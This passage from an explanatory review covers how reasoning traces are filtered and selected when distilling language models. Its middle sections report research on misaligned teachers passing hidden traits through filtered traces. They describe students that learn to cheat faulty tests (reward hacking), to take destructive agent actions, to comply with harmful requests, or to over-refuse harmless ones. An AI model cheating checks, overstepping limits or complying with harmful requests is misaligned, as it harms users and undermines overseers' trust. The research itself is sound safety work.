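### Rechecking a finished answer

A teacher can also waste steps after it has solved the problem. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes this in the training data for Metis-1.6 Logos, a 10-billion-parameter model that one researcher built from scratch. In their traces, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-0528 recounted or rechecked the result four to seven times after reaching the final answer, and Logos learned to do the same.

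Vollmer doesn't explain how the rechecks were counted and gives no count for Logos itself. The supporting evidence is the length of Logos's responses, which had a median of 23,400 tokens on AIME problems and 42,377 on the February 2026 HMMT contest. On HMMT, 36% of responses reached the limit of about 64,000 tokens.

Many of those responses were slow but still making progress. In a later evaluation that let every response finish, Logos scored 63.6% on the same contest, compared with 39.4% under the limit. The two tests sampled different numbers of responses, but that probably doesn't explain the 24-point gap.

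Some of the extra text was evidently unnecessary. After reinforcement learning that rewarded shorter answers, one version of Logos scored 42.4% on HMMT with a median of 7,964 tokens, less than a fifth of the original length. But its AIME score fell from 60% to 35%, so the training also cut reasoning the model needed.

A student can recheck its answer endlessly even if the teacher stopped after a few checks in every trace. Suppose the teacher always rechecks its answer five times and then stops. Each trace then contains five decisions to check again and one to stop, so a student that can't keep track of how many checks it has made will learn to check again with probability 5/6. At a temperature of 1, it will recheck five times on average, like its teacher. At 0.6, the average rises to about 15, and with greedy decoding the student never stops.

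The filter that Vollmer proposes would reject two kinds of trace:

- traces with more than two rounds of checking after the solution
- traces with more than 4,096 tokens of reasoning on easy problems, meaning those rated 2 or lower on a five-point difficulty scale

It would keep derivations of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens for olympiad mathematics and software engineering if the length is genuine.

In the calculation above, a student trained on traces with two rechecks would check again with probability 2/3. At a temperature of 0.6, the filter would therefore reduce the average from 15 rechecks to about three. Greedy decoding would still never stop, because checking again would remain more likely than stopping.

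Vollmer has not reported any measured effect of the filter, which is meant for the next model, Metis-1.7. Even that model's results won't isolate the filter's effect, because Vollmer is also replacing the teachers. The new training data leaves out 6.9 million examples from older models, including the R1-0528 and QwQ-32B traces in one large public dataset.

### Do second-hand traces cause loops?

Some developers believe that a student is more likely to loop if its teacher was distilled from another model. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) calls this "breathing second-hand smoke" and offers it as a partial explanation for the results of an experiment that trained five versions of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Each version trained on 5,000 examples, with the same coding prompts but different traces or answers.

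Two of the sets used traces from a generator that Wang had trained to imitate the reasoning of Qwen3.8-Max, a large model from the student's family. The generator takes a question and another model's answer and writes reasoning that leads to that answer. The table shows the students' final scores on two sets of programming problems.

| Source of the traces | Source of the answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Loops noticed |
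|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 64.6% | 52.4% | No |
| Wang's generator | Claude Fable 5 | 68.3% | 59.5% | No |
| Wang's generator | GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.2% | 60.1% | No |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0% | 24.6% | Yes |
| TraceInversion, an earlier method of reconstructing traces | GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.7% | 6.6% | Yes |

The last column is based on Wang's reading of the outputs. Wang saw the two weakest students repeat sentences with small variations or derive the same result repeatedly, but did not count how often. Each student also comes from a single training run.

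Wang's results fit the second-hand explanation poorly. The generator had learned only from Qwen3.8-Max, so its traces were one step further from any original source than Qwen3.8-Max's own. Yet the students trained on them did not loop. Wang also gives no evidence that Qwen3.8-Max was distilled. The worst student learned from traces that another method had reconstructed from answers, which is not the same as learning from a distilled teacher.

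It is also unclear whether the first student in the table learned from raw reasoning. Wang treats the Fable 5 text as the model's real trace, but if the dataset's makers collected it through Anthropic's ordinary interface, the text is a summary and is unlikely to contain loops.

A community model released on the model-sharing site Hugging Face also looped after training on reconstructed traces, though the evidence is weak and comes from the model's maker. *Qwen3.8-27B-Opus-Distill-v2*, by the user barozp, describes a student that was meant to learn from Claude Opus. Another user found that it looped when a prompt combined two format restrictions, such as "no prose" and "no markdown". When asked for a short function under those conditions, it used all 3,000 available tokens on rechecking and produced no answer.

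A small model turned out to have written 83% of the training traces by reconstructing them from summaries. Many followed a rigid template that listed the constraints and then verified them repeatedly. When barozp retrained the model on a different set of traces, believed to be genuine, the loop disappeared, but the model also lost its gain on GPQA Diamond.

For the final version, barozp kept the original prompts where possible and replaced the reconstructed traces with ones believed to be genuine. A language model then searched all 14,250 examples for the looping pattern and flagged 169, which barozp removed along with 2,429 examples of uncertain origin. The new model answered the two problem prompts in 87 and 73 tokens and a similar third prompt in 43. It also kept most of the gain on GPQA, scoring 47% compared with 23% before any distillation.

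Three prompts are a small test, and replacing most of the traces may have mattered more than removing 169 of them. The "genuine" traces may also be summaries, for the same reason as Wang's. Still, the case shows that a copied loop can be limited to a narrow kind of prompt. The first version's benchmark scores didn't reveal the loop, because benchmarks seldom combine restrictions in this way.

### Filters in open recipes

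Developers who publish their training recipes often filter out repetitive traces, but they rarely report what effect this has. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the open models of that name, lists "excessive repetition" and incomplete reasoning among the reasons for removing a trace, but gives no separate result for either filter.

Most of the mathematics traces for Olmo 3's reasoning models came from OpenThoughts3, the dataset behind OpenThinker3. QwQ-32B generated those traces with a limit of 16,000 tokens, so some broke off before an answer. A student model can't learn how to finish a solution from these incomplete traces. But unfinished traces tend to belong to hard problems, so deleting them would make the training set easier.

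The Olmo team therefore had QwQ-32B solve those problems again with a limit of 32,000 tokens and discarded only the traces that were still incomplete. This kept long but productive reasoning and removed most of the traces that would never have ended.

*JT-DA* (2025), a report on a model that analyses tables, gives more precise rules. One filter removes a trace if the same passage occurs more than 20 times. Another removes a trace if too large a share of its text consists of words from a fixed list of fillers, vague modifiers and contrasting conjunctions. The second filter resembles the branching-word measure of Li, Xi and colleagues, but it is meant to catch empty text rather than abandoned ideas.

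A limit of 20 identical passages catches only verbatim loops. It would miss R1's habit of proposing and dropping ideas, and it would also miss six rechecks worded differently. A much lower limit would start to remove sound derivations that reuse the same expressions.

*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) measured how removing a small group of poor traces affects looping. The teacher model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, worked on competition problems while Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its progress with a reference solution. Whenever the teacher stalled, the system cut the trace back to the last useful step and inserted a hint, using stronger hints after repeated stalls.

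Mahdavi and colleagues took a set of 2,009 traces and removed 219 finished ones in which hints of the strongest kind had led to no progress. They retrained the student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the rest and tested it with 1,440 attempts at olympiad proofs.

| | With the stalled traces | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that ended by themselves | 820 (57%) | 927 (64%) |
| Share of the other attempts that had become repetitive | 80% | 70% |
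| Average proof score, out of 7 | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| AIME accuracy | 64.4% | 64.2% |

The first two rows together imply that repetitive attempts fell from about 34% to 25% of all attempts. The student stopped more often but was no better at solving problems. Each training set had only one student, so part of the change could be due to chance.

The removed traces probably contained few literal loops, because the system cut repeated passages as the teacher wrote them. The student may have learned from these traces to keep going without making progress. Even after both measures, a quarter of its attempts became repetitive, which fits the evidence that students can loop even when their training data contains no loops. Filtering for correct answers did not solve the problem either. A student trained only on the 768 traces in which the teacher had succeeded without hints still often failed to stop.

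### Penalising the student's own loops

When a loop comes from the student rather than the data, the developer can collect the student's loops and train against them. *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (He, Yi and colleagues, 2026) does this with unlikelihood training, a 2019 method that lowers the probability of chosen text.

They first have the student solve problems that it won't see in training, and search its responses for passages that occur at least three times. They take up to 256 tokens from the third occurrence as the text to avoid, b, and everything before it as the context, C. The loss for one such example is

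$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|b|}\sum_{t=1}^{|b|}\log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(b_t \mid C, b_{<t})\bigr)$$

A token in the loop adds 4.6 to the sum if the student gives it a probability of 0.99, but only 0.01 if the probability is 0.01. The penalty applies only after the same context, so the student can still write the passage for the first time where it is useful.

This loss is safer than reversing the SFT loss, as REDI does for wrong traces. Both losses lower a token's score, which the model converts into a probability p. The unlikelihood loss lowers the score in proportion to p, so it acts most strongly inside a loop, where p is close to 1, and fades as the loop becomes unlikely. The reversed SFT loss lowers it in proportion to 1 − p, so it pushes hardest on tokens that are already improbable, which can make training unstable.

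He and colleagues added this penalty to on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the student that can also see the reference solution. This method has no teacher-written traces to filter, yet the students still looped. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the easier AMC 2023.

| Training | Accuracy | Responses that hit the token limit |
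|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation alone | 23.0% | 7.55% |
| With the loop penalty | 23.7% | 2.92% |
| With a loss for deciding when to stop | 26.3% | 6.46% |
| With both | 27.8% | 4.77% |

The loop penalty removed more than half of the responses that hit the limit but barely raised accuracy, presumably because the student still had to find a useful next step.

The loss in the third row addresses the opposite fault, stopping too soon. At every token, it trains the student to match the teacher's probability of ending the response. To check that early stopping was a real problem, He and colleagues took 93 wrong responses that were shorter than the teacher's correct ones, removed the token that ended each one, and let the teacher continue, which led to the right answer in 34 cases. A general length penalty would have made early stopping worse, but the loop penalty affects only repeated text.

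These experiments ran with Qwen3's thinking mode off, so the effect may differ for students that write long traces. The choice of loops also matters. When He and colleagues collected loops from a student that had already gone through self-distillation, the share of responses that hit the limit fell from 4.77% to 3.50%, and accuracy rose slightly to 28.4%. Those loops were probably closer to the ones the student would later produce.

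## Behaviour that transfers even through filtered traces

Wrong answers, false claims and loops appear in the text of a trace, so a developer can search for them. A disposition, such as a willingness to give harmful advice or cheat on tests, may leave no visible sign in a trace about arithmetic. Several experiments have tested whether a student model can still acquire such a disposition after a filter removes every trace that looks bad.

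### Mathematics from a misaligned teacher

*Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud, Le and colleagues (released in July 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026), is the best-known evidence that behaviour can transfer through filtered data. The title is their term for a student acquiring a trait from text unrelated to it. In the simplest version, the researchers prompted a teacher to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and filtered out everything else. A student trained on these lists named owls as its favourite animal more often than a control student trained on lists from the same model without the prompt.

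In the experiment closest to reasoning distillation, researchers trained a teacher model to be misaligned, meaning that it gave harmful or malicious answers to ordinary questions. The teacher then wrote step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers and harmless content. They trained a student on these traces and asked it open-ended questions unrelated to mathematics. According to IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, the student gave misaligned answers, while control students trained on similar traces from aligned teachers did not.

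Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, measured a similar effect in an open model. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad responses about medicine or sports, then used them as teachers for fresh copies of the same model. One set of prompts asked for advice, tutoring, critiques and summaries on many topics, and a strict filter removed misaligned responses from the teacher's text. The other set came from the MATH benchmark. The table shows how often the students gave coherent but misaligned answers after training. The rate was 6.7% before training and 83.3% for the teachers.

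| Training method | General prompts | MATH prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Teacher's full token probabilities on its own text | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation with reverse KL | 67.2% | 24.5% |

Training on mathematics transferred much less misalignment than training on general prompts, even with over six times as many examples per pass. Part of the rise in misalignment may come from the mathematics training itself, because the 6.7% baseline was measured on the untrained model. But an aligned teacher reduced misalignment in students that were already misaligned, so the teacher evidently matters too.

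Reverse KL did not protect the student from misalignment here, although it kept out a teacher's planted formatting errors in the ErrOPD experiments. Those errors depended on a token the student almost never wrote, whereas misalignment probably shifts the probabilities of many tokens the student already writes. Filtering the student's own text did not help either. When Askin and colleagues discarded 15% to 20% of the responses during on-policy training, the student became as misaligned as it did without the filter.

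### Why the starting model matters

*Subliminal Learning* includes a mathematical argument for why the effect should occur when teacher and student start from the same model. A simplified version uses a squared-error loss. Both models start with parameters θ₀. Training on the trait moves the teacher's parameters by a small step δ, in the direction that lowers a "trait loss". Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives that converts a small parameter change into a change in the model's output on input x. The teacher's output on a mathematics prompt x changes by about J(x)δ.

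The student now takes one gradient step, of size η, to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. Its parameters change by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J(x)^\top J(x)\right]\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta\theta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert J(x)\,\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. If the step is small, it lowers the trait loss or leaves it unchanged, whatever the prompts are about.

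In a simple example, a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. Its answer to a mathematics prompt is a + b, and its tendency to give harmful advice is a. Training the teacher to give harmful advice raises its a to 1, which also changes its mathematics answer to 1. A student that starts from the same model and learns this answer by gradient descent raises a and b equally, to 0.5 each, and so acquires half of the teacher's harmful tendency. A different model whose harmful tendency depended on a third parameter could learn the same answer without acquiring any of that tendency.

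When the two models start from different parameters, the student's derivatives no longer match the teacher's, and the product above can be negative. Even when they start from the same parameters, the argument covers only one small step and gives no minimum size for the effect. It also assumes that the student trains on the teacher's full output, whereas SFT uses only sampled tokens.

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2026) examines how traits can transfer through sampled tokens alone, and finds that the transfer depends mainly on a small set of "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would write different things. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) proposes that a prompt such as "you love owls" acts much like adding a fixed vector to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar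 vector. The same vector would usually represent something else in an unrelated model.

### Replications and failures

Outside researchers can't repeat the original GPT-4.1 experiments exactly, because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service used in them. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the number-list result in Qwen2.5-7B and extended it to other traits. After training on lists from a teacher prompted to love Donald Trump, Qwen named Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of responses, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But lists from teachers prompted to love elephants, dogs or tigers made Qwen name those animals less often. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral 8B.

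Two further studies tested text that is richer than numbers:

- Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, trained GPT-4.1 nano on faithful paraphrases written by a biased copy of itself. Despite strict filtering, two of five animal preferences transferred strongly.
- *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that students of unsafe agents became more likely to take destructive actions when instructions were ambiguous. In one setting, unsafe behaviour rose 20 points above that of a matched control, though the results varied widely between training runs. Neither keyword filtering nor an automated auditor prevented it.

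*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) argues that the effect is fragile. In the experiments, it appeared with LoRA at only some sizes of the added weights, and not when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of responses with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

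*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) contradicts part of this. It reports transfer when training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small open model. It also tests whether a shared start is necessary, using versions of Pythia that differ in initial weights, pretraining data order, or both. The table shows how many students preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did, and the typical size of the effect among those students.

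| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median effect among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared start is therefore not necessary, but without one the effect is usually tiny. The small effect may explain why Blank and colleagues found no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student. They tested three traits with one standard recipe, while Tang and colleagues searched many training settings for any student that beat the controls. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training that was long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

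Transfer between different models may be less restricted in on-policy distillation. When the student learned from the teacher's token probabilities, a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This signal is less hidden, because a teacher that prefers bears can give the word "bear" a higher probability even where the student writes something else. In a related test with a truncated loss, excluding animal names greatly reduced the transfer. A filter that searches only the text would miss these probabilities.

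### Honest code from a teacher told to cheat

A filter that checks only the answer can also leave visible signs of a disposition in the trace. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to cheat by writing code that returned the wrong value for that input. A system prompt told it to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and it cheated in 28% of its responses.

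The researchers sampled ten responses per problem and used a language-model judge to help select honest ones. They then checked the selection by hand and removed two or three cheating solutions that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, all with honest code. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the system prompt that had encouraged cheating.

When the researchers removed the prompt encouraging cheating from the training examples, training on the honest solutions made the model cheat significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before. When they kept the prompt, training on the same solutions reduced cheating.

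The reasoning probably explains much of this. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition "to work around the incorrect expectations" but then wrote correct code. With the prompt removed, the student learned to think about satisfying faulty tests without being asked.

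Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the same data. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. But in every model, removing the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on signals that a reader can't see. The researchers did not train a student on the code alone, which would have directly measured how much the reasoning contributed. Nobody tested a filter that also rejected traces about gaming the tests, which might remove much of the effect.

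### What planted traits can establish

In all of these experiments, researchers trained or prompted the teacher to have the trait, and hidden transfer was usually strongest between copies of the same model. Many developers distil across model families, as DeepSeek did when it trained Qwen and Llama students on R1's traces, and those students might not acquire a hidden trait. The experiments show what a filter can miss, but they don't establish what usually transfers from a frontier model. Azarbal and colleagues think their mechanism is almost certainly not why current frontier models cheat on tests.

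Developers have more reason for concern when they train a model on its own traces or those of a closely related model. They also commonly remove a prompt before training, and the cheating experiment shows that the prompt's influence can remain in the traces.

### Refusals after training on ordinary traces

Training on reasoning can weaken a student's refusals even when nobody has given the teacher a bad trait. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics responses with correct answers from Qwen3-32B. To control for the effects of ordinary fine-tuning, they trained another copy on the same questions and written solutions without the reasoning traces. They gave each model harmful requests from the HEx-PHI safety test and counted the responses that a GPT-4.1 judge gave the highest harmfulness score.

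| Qwen3-14B-Base | Harmful responses | Responses that rationalise the request |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Trained on solutions only | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| Trained on traces and solutions | 53.7% | 67.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the harmful share by 3.3 points, and including the traces raised it by another 30.4 points. Two other base models showed the same pattern. The traces were about mathematics, so a filter for harmful content would have removed little or nothing.

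After training on traces, the model's responses often began with a warning, suggested that the request could be "for educational purposes", and then gave the harmful details. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep working on a problem until it found a way around each obstacle, including its own tendency to refuse. The rationalising phrases can't be the whole cause, because they also became much more common in the control model, which was trained only on the solutions and gave few additional harmful responses. The traces also contained far more text than the solutions, so the control doesn't fully separate the effect of the reasoning style from that of the amount of training.

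These students started as base models, which had not had the usual safety training. Released students show similar weaknesses, though the evidence is less carefully controlled. Guha and colleagues found that SFT on reasoning also weakened the existing safety training of Qwen2.5 models, and their OpenThinker-7B had a harmfulness rate of 36.8%. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), DeepSeek's R1-distilled Llama 8B complied with 44% of harmful requests before any further fine-tuning.

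Distillation can make a model refuse too much as well as too little. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that distilled models refused too many harmless prompts in a test of ethical judgement, but also gave more stereotyped responses to ordinary prompts (10.5%, compared with 4.9% for instruction-tuned models). Guha and colleagues think OpenThinker3's refusals are weak partly because its training data included no safety examples, and they recommend adding some in future work.

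## Choosing a subset: size, repetition, length and fit to the student

Developers also leave out traces that have nothing wrong with them. A smaller set takes less compute to generate, and a student may learn more from traces of a certain length, difficulty or style. This selection is hard to test because removing traces changes both the amount and the content of the training.

Suppose a developer has N traces with an average length of ℓ tokens, makes E passes over them and uses B traces for each update. Then

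$$\text{updates} = \frac{N E}{B}, \qquad \text{training tokens} = N E\,\ell$$

Halving the number of traces with everything else fixed halves both the training tokens and the number of updates, so the student may do worse just because it had less training. Shortening the traces reduces the tokens but not the number of updates.

### Few traces, many passes

Two projects drew attention to very small training sets in early 2025. Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 hard questions in mathematics, science and logic for s1, and Ye and colleagues curated a set of similar size for LIMO. Both sets worked well with 32B students, which suggested that a few well-chosen traces are enough, although the students trained on each trace five times in s1 and 15 times in LIMO.

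Kopiczko and colleagues tested the number of passes separately. They drew random sets of 200 to 51,200 traces from the public training data for Olmo 3's 7B reasoning model and trained three base models on them. Each update used one trace, and no run made more than 51,200 updates, so a student could see many traces once or a few traces many times. Since the small sets were random samples of the large one, runs with the same number of updates also used roughly the same number of tokens.

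The table shows average scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA after 51,200 updates.

| Traces | Passes | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B averaged 39% after 32 passes over 1,600 traces and 17% after one pass over 51,200. The 1,600 traces were chosen at random, so the gain did not come from picking better ones. The learning rate probably doesn't explain it either, because Kopiczko and colleagues picked it by testing the single pass over the full set, which should have favoured that run.

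Scores stopped rising once the students had memorised their traces. After 16 passes, Olmo3-7B's most likely next token matched the training text 98% of the time. Qwen3-4B memorised its traces sooner, and its scores fell after eight passes. The researchers suggest using the rate of matching tokens to decide when to stop. The usual method, stopping when the loss on held-out traces rises, would have ended the runs while test scores were still improving.

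### Learning to finish

Much of the gain may come from learning to finish a response. Across the three tests, Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its responses within the 30,000-token limit after the single pass and 89% after 32 passes. The limit was three times the length of the longest training trace. A response that hits the limit usually contains no final answer and counts as wrong.

In a separate evaluation on GPQA, Kopiczko and colleagues counted finished and unfinished responses.

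| Training of Olmo3-7B | Responses that finished | Correct, all responses | Correct, finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 traces, 1 pass | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 12,800 traces, 4 passes | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 3,200 traces, 16 passes | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Overall accuracy tripled, but accuracy among finished responses hardly changed, so on this test repetition mainly helped the student reach an answer. It may also have improved the reasoning, because the single-pass student probably finished more often on easy questions, while the 16-pass student finished almost all the questions with nearly the same accuracy.

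It is unclear why repetition teaches a student to finish, and Kopiczko and colleagues treat the cause as an open problem. With one trace per update, every student in the first table trained on the end of a trace 51,200 times, so the number of endings can't explain the difference. Perhaps the single-pass student makes more small errors, which lead it into text unlike any training trace, where it hasn't learned to stop. Repetition also made the students' predictions less spread out, so random sampling would cause fewer such errors.

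Many passes could also harm a student's factual knowledge, as they did when Gekhman and colleagues trained a model on unfamiliar facts. But on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Kopiczko and colleagues found that many passes over 200 traces lowered the score less than a single pass over a larger set with the same number of updates. They scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the listed options, so the result doesn't show whether the student invents facts when it writes freely.

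### A cost that appears later

Developers often train a reasoning model again, for example to follow everyday instructions. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) tested whether reasoning learned from repeated texts survives this further training. Sheikh trained three copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. Each copy received 140 updates of 32 solutions.

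The table shows accuracy on 221 mathematics problems. The ordinary later stage was one pass over 8,544 instructions unrelated to mathematics. The harsh stage was 20 updates on the same kind of data at three times the learning rate.

| Training texts | Problems | Times each text was seen | After reasoning training | After the ordinary stage | After the harsh stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated solutions | 579 | 7.7 | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% |
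| Many solutions, once each | 4,480 | 1 | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| New solutions to repeated problems | 579 | 1 | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

The three students were equally accurate at first. In the ordinary later stage, the student with repeated solutions lost 9.4 points, while the second student gained 0.2. The third student saw the same 579 problems just as often and lost nothing, so repeating the solutions caused the loss, not the small number of problems.

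Sheikh offers a partial explanation based on how LoRA works. The adapter adds the product of two small matrices, U and V, to each weight matrix W it changes. A later update that changes U by ΔU and V by ΔV therefore changes the weights by about

$$\Delta W \approx U\,\Delta V + \Delta U\,V$$

An update of the same size moves the weights further when U and V are already larger. Repetition had made U about twice as large, perhaps because identical texts push it in the same direction on every pass. Later updates then moved the weights 1.6 times as far as in the student that saw each solution once.

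A developer can avoid most of the damage by merging the adapter into the model and starting a new adapter. The student with repeated solutions then scored 96.2% after the ordinary stage, although it still lost 9.4 points more in the harsh stage than the student trained on each solution once. In a third, milder stage, filling 6.25% of each batch with original solutions cut the extra loss from 13.1 points to 1.1. Without either precaution, five updates of reasoning training still restored nearly all the accuracy lost in the harsh stage.

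The size of the effect is uncertain, since the extra loss ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points across repeats of the harsh stage. Traces from gpt-oss-120b gave the same pattern, with a larger loss in the harsh stage and a smaller one in the milder stage. Sheikh did not test reasoning training that changes all the weights, the method used for the s1 and LIMO students.

Repetition also worked badly for teaching a new skill. Sheikh trained the same base model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, which it did correctly only 0.2% of the time before training. After the same number of updates, the student trained on repeated solutions reached 37.9%, while the one that saw each solution once reached 66.3%. A few repeated traces may be enough to bring out a skill the student already has, but a new skill seems to need more variety.

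### Why more traces still helped

In the *OpenThoughts* project, scores kept rising with the number of traces. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 41.0% on AIME 2025 after training on 100,000 traces from the final dataset and 53.3% after training on all 1.2 million. Its score on GPQA Diamond rose less, from 51.0% to 53.7%.

Both runs made five passes with the same batch size, so the larger one had about twelve times as many updates and tokens. The result doesn't contradict the case for repetition, because Kopiczko and colleagues held the number of updates fixed, while Guha and colleagues increased it along with the data. Guha and colleagues also made more passes over their smaller sets, up to 13 for those with fewer than 1,000 traces.

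Kopiczko and colleagues also found that extra traces can help when the amount of training grows with them, provided the teacher is good enough. They trained Olmo3-7B for 16 passes over mathematics traces from two teachers. Going from 400 traces to 1,600 raised its average score from 26.1% to 35.5% with Qwen3-8B as the teacher, but only from 20.6% to 20.8% with the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B.

Developers can also get more traces by asking the teacher the same question many times. Guha and colleagues tested this using sets of 31,600 examples each, so that every model trained for the same number of updates. In science, with duplicate questions removed, the overall average was 35.0% with one answer per question, 35.8% with four and 36.2% with 16. In mathematics, four answers per question did best, followed by 16.

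These differences are small, with standard errors of about half a point. More usefully, 16 answers to each of about 2,000 questions worked as well as one answer to each of 31,600. Because good questions are scarce, Guha and colleagues used 16 answers per question throughout the final recipe so that the dataset could grow. Results from Sheikh's third student suggest that new answers to old questions also help by avoiding repetition of the same text.

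*OpenMMReasoner* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a bigger gain for questions about images. Going from one answer per question to eight raised a 7B student's average score from 50.5% to 55.2%. But the training set also grew, from about 59,000 examples to 583,000, and each student trained until its performance levelled off.

### Choosing difficult questions

Guha and colleagues found that harder questions make better training data. For code, they had GPT-4o-mini rate the difficulty of each question and kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, they kept the questions that drew the longest responses from a language model. The best selection rule improved the average by about 4% in the mathematics experiments and 6% in the code experiments, compared with random selection.

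The source of the questions also mattered. In the code experiments, questions from the two best sources gave an average of 41.3%, while a mix of 16 sources gave 36.4%. All of these sets had 31,600 examples, so size doesn't explain either result.

Filtering by difficulty had the opposite effect in OpenMMReasoner. The teacher was Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct, and every answer had already passed a correctness check. Zhang, Wu and colleagues estimated difficulty from how often the teacher's earlier attempts were correct. They also tried a length filter that removed very short examples.

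| Filter | Average of three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Length | 54.2% |
| Difficulty | 51.3% |

Zhang, Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to less varied answers, but the filtered sets were also smaller, which could explain much of the drop. The student's score with the difficulty filter is close to the 50.5% it reached with one answer per question.

Guha and colleagues used difficulty to choose questions from a large pool, always filling the set to the same size, whereas Zhang, Wu and colleagues used it to remove examples from a finished set. Choosing hard questions before generating traces may therefore help even if deleting the easy ones afterwards does not.

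### Shorter traces

Long traces take a lot of compute to train on, and the student learns to write equally long ones. A developer can leave out the longest traces or shorten every trace. Guha and colleagues tried both with 12,000 traces from their final dataset.

| Training traces | Average length in tokens | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11,593 | 34.0% | 45.6% |
| Only those up to 8,192 tokens | 4,775 | 22.0% | 44.4% |
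| Only those up to 4,096 tokens | 2,305 | 18.3% | 42.6% |
| Only those up to 2,048 tokens | 1,343 | 16.7% | 32.3% |
| All, with self-checking removed | 328 | 5.0% | 31.5% |

The three length limits reduced the number of traces as well as their length, so the students trained on them got fewer updates and far fewer tokens. A fair test would add short traces until the token counts matched.

The last row keeps all the traces but only about 3% of their text. Guha and colleagues describe the change as removing phrases such as "wait" and "but wait", but the fall in length shows that most of the reasoning was removed too. In the Sky-T1 experiments, removing only the phrases lowered the score by about three points. The large drop here probably comes from losing the reasoning, so it is weak evidence about the value of the phrases.

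Cutting off the end of the reasoning can be worse than removing all of it. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to do tasks on websites. The teacher, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote reasoning before each action, such as clicking a button. This text is probably not the model's raw trace, since Google shows only summaries of Gemini's thoughts. The training set had 2,322 records of tasks that Gemini 3 Pro had also judged to be completed.

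| Reasoning in the training records | Success on WebArena (381 tasks) |
|---|---|
| Full | 41.5% |
| None, actions only | 33.6% |
| Truncated | 26.8% to 31.0% |
| Model before training | 31.0% |

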